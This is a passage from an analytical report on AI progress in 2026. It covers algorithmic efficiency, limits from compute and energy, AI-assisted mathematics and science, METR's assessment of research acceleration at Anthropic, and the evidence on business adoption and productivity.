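Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 budgets and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues discovered contributed a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the gain, measured in doublings, and both help more when developers have larger budgets.

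The eight-month figure therefore depends on which model is used as the yardstick. Measured against an LSTM, algorithms improved every year after 2017, partly because developers kept training larger transformers, but they improved much less when measured against the 2017 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the progress may be explained by growth in computing power rather than the passage of time. If they are right, developers who stopped increasing their budgets would also lose some of the growth from algorithms, and the estimate of 7 points a year with flat spending is too high.

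This account also bears on Robin Hanson's view that AI innovation comes in many small steps. In it, two changes were worth far more than all the others combined, which makes the innovation very lumpy, but the benefits still arrived gradually as budgets grew.

However, this is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, and small errors in the exponents would become large errors in the estimated savings. Also, no one knows for sure how developers balanced model size and the amount of training text before Hoffmann's paper.

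Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 critique of Ho's estimate by Whitfill, who argues that the more efficient models in the historical record tended to be larger, and that correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold. Spread over eleven years, that would lengthen the halving time only from about nine months to about twelve. A month after Gundlach's paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the Epoch index, estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores and got results consistent with earlier work. Because it used the record of existing models, it can't show how much of the progress would have happened on a fixed budget.

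The evidence for rapid algorithmic progress is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it would continue without growing investment is weak. Ho's and Gundlach's figures also cover only pre-training up to 2023. They do not measure improvements in reinforcement learning, which may or may not depend on scale in the same way.

### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

The recent speed-up in the growth of horizons may come partly from developers devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, attributes the speed-up to this shift and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large.

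Suppose a developer uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning one year and 50% two years later. Reinforcement learning then gets fifty times as much computing power, even if the total stays constant. After that, the share can at most double, and any further growth has to come from a larger total. If such a shift explains much of the faster trend since 2023, the 197-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019 may be a better guide to the next few years than the 129-day doubling time since 2023.

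The Epoch index showed no such slowdown by November 2026, when Fable 5.2 scored above the trend. The slowdown could still happen for the proposed reason, a little later than predicted.

### Money, power, chips and text

Investment depends partly on the technology, because customers pay for models that are useful to them. This is the feedback loop in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, and there is some evidence that it is working. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Spending on training grew about 3.2-fold a year, so revenue has more than kept up. But the acceleration comes largely from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has grown three- or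 fourfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain that rate once it makes up most of the total.

Even a healthy loop cannot sustain rapid growth in spending indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs at about $500 million in early 2026. If that grew 3.2-fold a year, a single run would cost over $50 billion in 2030 and about $540 billion in 2032. By 2034 it would cost about $5.5 trillion, roughly a sixth of the yearly output of the United States. Spending growth would have to slow before then, probably by the early 2030s, unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

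Electricity could become a limit sooner. Blackwell's fourfold improvement came about two years after the previous design, so chips have recently been doubling their work per unit of electricity each year. That figure is for running models, but even if training improved as fast, 4.1-fold annual growth in computing power would double the electricity needed each year. If a training run draws 100 megawatts today, its equivalent in five years would draw more than 3 gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but they would still need new power stations and transmission lines.

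The amount of training text also has to double every year, because under Hoffmann's rule it should grow with the square root of computing power. The limit on chips is harder to judge, because a developer can increase its supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's production. Once the largest developers use most of that production, their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories and improve chip designs.

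Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030 because data or energy runs short. They find it equally conceivable that progress will continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. This makes an abrupt stop in the next year or two less likely, but it is weak evidence about progress as far ahead as 2030.

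Faster research could make up for slower growth in spending. If spending stayed flat, algorithms would need to improve about 9-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold to keep the total in the table at 11.6. The computing power needed for a given result would have to halve in a little under four months, about twice as fast as in Ho's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. That is roughly the speed-up needed, but the estimate has a range of 1.3 to 3 and comes from a period when budgets were still growing.

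## AI at work in research and invention

AI can help with research, including research on AI, which is the main reason to expect it to improve faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did. A steam engine, for example, couldn't help anyone design a better steam engine. The contrast with computers is less sharp, because they have helped engineers design new computers for decades. By late 2026, AI had clearly sped up mathematics. The evidence is thinner in the laboratory sciences, and much of the best evidence about AI research itself is secret.

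### Mathematics in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

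Four days later OpenAI settled an old question about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result may not make neural networks faster, even though they spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and a method with a better exponent can still be slower at the sizes that models use.

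To find out how unusual the year was, djbinder ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 of 100 open problems in six months. Thirty-two is roughly 90 times as many. The two lists differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but djbinder's own figures also imply a more than 60-fold increase.

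The count measures how famous the problems are, which is not quite the same as how important or hard they are. One proof can also settle several of them. In October, for example, OpenAI released a proof that confined the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to a narrower strip than any earlier proof had. The same argument ruled out a troublesome kind of exception called a Siegel zero, which is a major result in itself. These limitations of the count are far too small to explain a 60-fold increase.

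### What one release cost

That proof was part of a much larger release on October 6, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. By the company's account, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

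Each result took on average about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, at an estimated cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 or so problems that the model fully solved. A mathematician might spend years on one of these problems. OpenAI did not use the standard procedure for the proof about the zeta function, which probably took far more computing.

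Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, so AI's success does not come mainly from searching enormous numbers of cases for one. Success of that kind would be weak evidence that AI can build an argument. In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### How typical is mathematics?

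Most research is less convenient for AI than mathematics is. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures, and its developer can use the same check as a reward in reinforcement learning. Ease of checking matters even within mathematics. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath*, includes only those whose solutions a program can verify, because people are slow to check proofs written in ordinary prose and make mistakes. The first set leaned towards combinatorics and number theory, where such problems were easiest to find. But the range of checkable mathematics is growing because AI can now translate written proofs into formal ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026.

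Failed attempts are also cheap. OpenAI published results on about one problem in eleven, so at $1,000 an attempt, each result costs about $11,000. If each attempt were a $10 million clinical trial with the same success rate, each result would cost more than $100 million, and the answers would take years to arrive.

People also had to pose the problems. Until the summer of 2026, many of AI's best-known successes were answers to questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how mathematicians have been studying what makes these problems unusual in order to guess how AI will affect the rest of mathematics. Some of Erdős's statements were ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, often had to work out what he had meant. From January 2024 to August 2025,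 111 entries on the list changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta notes that some of the solutions were years old and had only just come to light, so a rise in the number of solved problems can partly reflect searches of existing literature.

The supply of good problems may run short. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in a September 2026 post, compares them to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. A rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first, so he fears that mathematicians will stop sharing their ideas. In any case, Djbinder's count could keep rising at its recent pace for only about thirteen months after December, when 68 of the 100 problems were left.

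The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that some will follow once people understand the new ideas in the papers. That seems right, since old mathematics has often found later uses, but those uses would come after a delay. The mathematical results are very strong evidence of better models and faster research, but hardly any evidence about economic growth in the next few years.

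### Scientists' output and choice of topics

In other sciences, a program can't check whether a discovery is real, so researchers studying AI's effects usually count papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

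These figures compare two groups of people that probably differed before any of them used AI. A scientist in a large, well-funded laboratory is more likely both to try new tools and to publish a lot. Much of the AI in these papers was also older and narrower than today's language models.

The study also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed papers on a kind of map, with similar papers close together, and the range of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the others. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work also engaged with one another 22% less. Their explanation is that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

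A narrowing of less than 5% is small compared with a threefold difference in output. But an invention in the method of invention is expected to open new areas of research, as the microscope did, and there is no sign of that here. It could still happen later, since scientists with a new instrument have often started by using it on things they already studied.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) for signs that a language model had helped with the writing. They then compared the output of authors who had started using one with that of similar authors who hadn't. Output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. The gains were largest among researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably saved a lot of time on writing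 in English.

So a good part of this increase may come from faster writing rather than faster science. The quality of the papers also suggests this. Among papers written with a language model, those with more complex prose tended to be worse, whereas complex prose used to be a sign of a better paper. However, researchers who used a language model cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent papers, which doesn't fit well with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. But Hao and colleagues studied different tools, and a chatbot that helps someone search the literature may well have a different effect from a network trained on a large data set.

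Researchers would like an experiment in which a company gives AI to some of its scientists and not to others, then counts inventions. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) appeared to report one, but its results should not be relied on. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. The paper described a firm that introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, after which they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. These numbers still appear in discussions of AI and science.

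### In the laboratory

AI has produced good laboratory results where machines can do the experiments and measure the outcome. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the measurements went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the test protein was 40% below the previous best.

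This applies the same procedure to chemistry as in mathematics, with many quick attempts and an automatic score for each. A biologist who studies ageing in mice can't work this way, because each experiment has to wait for the mice to age.

AI helped much less when people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research group Active Site (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do a series of standard laboratory tasks with either language models or ordinary internet access. Only 5.2% of the group with language models finished the core series, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The results suggest that knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty, but they may not hold for scientists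 or for today's models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Research on AI is closer to mathematics than to biology. It consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, and most experiments produce a numerical result. If AI is speeding up any field other than mathematics, it should be speeding up AI research.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic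 gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate changes a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
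|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also mentions the possibility that recent models have become overfitted to the tests. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is a broader claim than what METR measured. Models improve fastest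 on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the speed-up extends to messier work.

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If the company really is moving twice as fast as before, AI adds about 0.8 years' worth of progress at the old speed each year, and without AI the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, AI adds about a quarter of a year's progress per year.

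METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's role. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

In informal polls, some employees put the speed-up as high as twelve times. METR gave these answers little weight, with good reason. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

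### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of the work, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

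The redactions don't seem to hide a clear answer. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. But readers have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that criticising a company's redactions may make it harder for a group to get access next time.

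Anthropic disclosed less publicly than privately about how much AI had sped up its research. In August it said the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

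This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

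The policy allows for that, since the threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. But as evidence, the statement is only a forecast. It deserves some weight because Anthropic knows more about its future models than outsiders do. The company also had mixed motives. A company about to sell shares may want to appear fast-moving, but invoking its own safety threshold also invites people to ask why it doesn't slow down.

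### Eight times as much code

If AI writes code very quickly, other parts of the work soon limit how fast research can go. Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each of its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, but this does not mean its research went eight times as fast.

A note published by METR tries to work out what the eightfold increase does imply. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and designing experiments. A standard assumption in economics then gives

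research output = √(code × other work)

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, researchers could at best have doubled both. Instant coding would free half of their day for other work, and doubling that work would require only twice as much code. So either some of the extra code is replacing other work, or much of it has little value.

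There are signs of the second. Programmers in METR's earlier experiment wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, and people with an AI assistant also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. If it now takes 1.8 lines to do what one line did before, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and research output rises 2.1-fold. If half of the remaining code is also barely useful, output rises only about 1.5-fold. METR's researchers disagree about how much to conclude from a single number like this.

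### Experiments, computing power and judgement

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, has suggested a rough formula in which the pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed and the 0.45 power of the available computing power. By this formula, if researchers become 2.8 times as fast but get no extra chips, progress speeds up only 1.8 times. Without extra chips, they would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace, more than 12 times as fast to quadruple it, and more than 40 times as fast to increase it eightfold.

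In this formula, a shortage of computing power slows progress but never puts a fixed limit on its speed. If experiments can't be replaced at all, there would be such a limit, just as a project must take at least an hour if one hour-long step remains after AI has done the other nine. The exponents are guesses, and they could shift. A researcher with more time can plan an experiment better and get the same information from fewer chips. But AI systems that do research also need chips, which then can't be used for experiments or for paying customers.

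METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up although the growth in training compute did not, so a fixed rate of growth in computing power has not yet prevented an acceleration. Computing power was still growing, however, and nobody has observed what happens when it stops. The assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a point Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks, so the public cannot see the reasons for this conclusion.

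Research judgement may be harder to automate than coding. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had mostly sped up "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In October, METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life". METR also asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and the physicists had the impression that models are poor at deciding which question to pursue.

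Training an AI to choose research directions is also difficult. A program can check within minutes whether code runs, but learning whether an idea for a new model is good may take months and a very expensive training run, so a company gets few such results in a year. Human researchers learn from the same scarce results, and some still develop good judgement, so the scarcity can't make the skill impossible to learn.

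Mathematics gives some reason to doubt that judgement will remain a human task for long. Finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis required many decisions about which approach was promising, and according to Alpöge, Claude was well ahead of him by the end. But a mathematician can usually test a promising step with few resources, by trying to prove it, while an AI researcher may need several thousand chips to test a promising idea.

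## Adoption and productivity in firms

AI developers use their own models heavily, but most other firms have been slower to adopt AI. By late 2026 about a quarter of American firms used it, usually for only a few purposes, and most executives had seen no effect on productivity. Individual workers, particularly programmers, report much larger gains. Economists would expect this gap early in the life of a general-purpose technology, but also if AI were less useful than it seems.

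### Why one survey finds 17% and another 88%

Baily and colleagues compare two surveys that seem to contradict each other. The US Census Bureau found that roughly 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, and since most firms are small, few of these are large corporations. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, and many of them worked for large corporations.

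Both figures have since risen. The Census figure went from 17.3% in November 2025 to about 19% in March 2026 (a little above the figure Baily and colleagues give) and 25.0% in late October, as tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) puts McKinsey's figure for 2026 at 89%.

The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. That wording excluded uses such as a bakery writing its advertisements with a chatbot. When the Bureau asked about any business function instead, the share rose to 17.3%, so the increase is not evidence of growth. In October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Willison (2026) describes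 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. This seems to have made little difference, since the share was 24.6% before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the two surveys after it.

Firm size explains much of the gap between the surveys, but not all of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. In Willison's chart, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, still less than half of McKinsey's figure. People who choose to answer a survey about AI may be more likely to work somewhere that uses it. And whoever fills in the Census form for a large firm may not know whether other employees use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes used it in firms that had not formally adopted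 it.

Other measures fall in between. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives in four countries. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, counts how many of its customers pay for AI, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares its figure with the others:

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late October 2026 | Representative sample of US firms with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
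| Ramp, September 2026 | US customers of one payments company | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third at firms with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |

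The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the Ramp figure as evidence that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. The Census figure is a much better guide to American firms in general, and the McKinsey figure to large international ones.

### How much people use it

A firm would count as an AI user in any of these surveys if one person in marketing used a chatbot. Among the firms that Bonney and colleagues classed as users, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

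Surveys of workers show the same shallow use. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that half of American employees told Gallup in February 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 28% used it several times a week and 13% every day. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) finds that for more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use AI for them, but the share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

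Depth of use is growing quickly, however. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The amount of text it produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers, which a count of adopting firms would miss. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the volume of text is only a rough measure of useful work because longer answers aren't necessarily better.

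The effects on firms have been small so far. About nine in ten executives in Yotzov's survey said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms in the Census survey saw no effect on their number of employees, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's profits, about the same share as a year earlier.

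### Twice the code, but not twice the software

Software is the best place to look for the missing productivity gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, programmers with an early AI assistant submitted about 26% more code changes a week, according to the business network Vistage.

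Newer tools have larger effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise. This is fairly good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much value, because developers with a target for code changes may split one change into two or work on things they would otherwise have left alone.

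In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

This might suggest that most of the extra code is worthless, but a simpler explanation also fits the numbers. Suppose that coding used to take 36% of the work behind a release, and that design, testing, review and everything else took the other 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the work per release falls to

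0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and a team can produce 1 / 0.77, or 1.3 times, as many releases. So a 180% rise in coding would lead to a 30% rise in releases even if every line were useful. The 36% is the share that makes the sum work, not a measurement, but it isn't an implausible one. Even if coding took no time at all, releases in this example could rise by only 56%.

To get more than that, the firm has to change the other 64%. It might let a program approve routine changes, or have one person design and build a feature that used to pass through three teams. This is co-invention, which a firm can't buy ready-made from a software company. Programmers have even less control over downloads, since customers have to want the product and find out that it exists.

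### What co-invention costs

*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG used an AI assistant to move clients from one business software system to another. KPMG bought the assistant from the software company SAP, which also sells it to KPMG's competitors. KPMG's own records of past projects made the assistant useful, but somebody had to decide which of three million documents were worth giving it. Afterwards, coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day.

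Castellacci relates this to what Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein found in the 1990s, when firms were adopting business computing. Firms could not easily replace their own co-invention with products on the market, because it depended on knowledge of their processes and data. Co-invention also cost more for complicated and unusual applications. A firm can therefore start using the technology for ordinary letters at once, but may need a year to adapt it to a billing system with thirty years of undocumented exceptions.

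In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in Anthropic's records of firms that connect Claude to their own software. They concluded that difficulty gathering the right information for the model may hold back advanced uses, and that some firms would first have to modernise their data. Price seemed to matter less. By mid-2026, though, about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that the running costs of AI had limited their use of it.

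### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces one unit a year. For the first two years after it buys AI, ten of them stop producing and redesign how the firm works. In the third year they return to production, and the new processes let everyone produce 15% more than before.

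| Year | Recorded output | Change in recorded productivity | Output including the new processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | −10% | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 0% | 100 |
| 3 | 115 | +28% | 115 |
| 4 | 115 | 0% | 115 |

In years 1 and 2 the ten employees make something valuable, but because the firm doesn't sell it, statisticians count their hours and none of their output. Productivity therefore seems to fall. On a chart it dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J.

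Official productivity figures also mismeasure the later gain, showing 15 extra units when the true improvement is 11. The firm invested 20 units of output in its new processes, and if that investment must bring in 20% a year to cover wear and a normal profit, 4 of the 15 units are just the return on it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would have put the level of US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

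This theory is hard to use in defence of AI, because in year 2 nobody can tell the firm from one whose reorganisation will fail. The J-curve predicts weak productivity figures, but we would also see them if AI did little. Esposito and Zhang admit the same problem with their model of employment. It predicts no visible effect on payrolls by early 2026, and they find none, but the theory that AI has no effect predicts the same thing.

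Most firms also probably haven't reached the dip yet. A firm whose managers use AI for ninety minutes a week has not reassigned a tenth of its staff to redesigning its work. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the firms with the largest gains fundamentally redesign how they work, but these firms made up only about 6% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026. Successful firms may have more money for such projects, so this doesn't prove that redesign causes the gains. If it does, most of the costs and benefits are still to come.

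### Estimates for the whole economy

So far AI has affected the US economy mainly through the construction of data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that this had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because most of the money is spent on imports, such as chips made in Taiwan, which add nothing to American output. He puts the gain at about 0.6% when he includes the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

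Both effects come from people spending money on AI or because of it, and they would fade if the spending stopped. Neither is evidence that AI helps anyone do more work in an hour. Furman calls the signs of such a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

Workers' own reports suggest a larger effect. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes a quarterly survey of how much time generative AI saves workers. Vistage reports that the survey's team used the early 2025 results to estimate savings of 1.6% of all American work hours, enough to have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared. The actual gain could be smaller, because workers who finish early may not use the time to produce more, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

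For the future, the best-known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he multiplies three numbers: the share of work that AI could affect, the part of it that firms will find worth handing over within ten years, and the average saving in cost. He used 20%, 23% and about 14%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 = 0.0064

With unrounded inputs, the total productivity gain over a decade is 0.66%. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments used to estimate the cost saving involved tasks that are easy to learn.

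Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) with inputs they considered more realistic. Their middle estimate was 0.68 percentage points every year, about ten times as much, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. A difference of that size doesn't require a wild assumption anywhere, because the inputs multiply. The right-hand column here is an illustration and not their calculation:

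| | Acemoglu | A more optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | 50% |
| Part worth handing over within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in cost | 14% | 25% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.25% |

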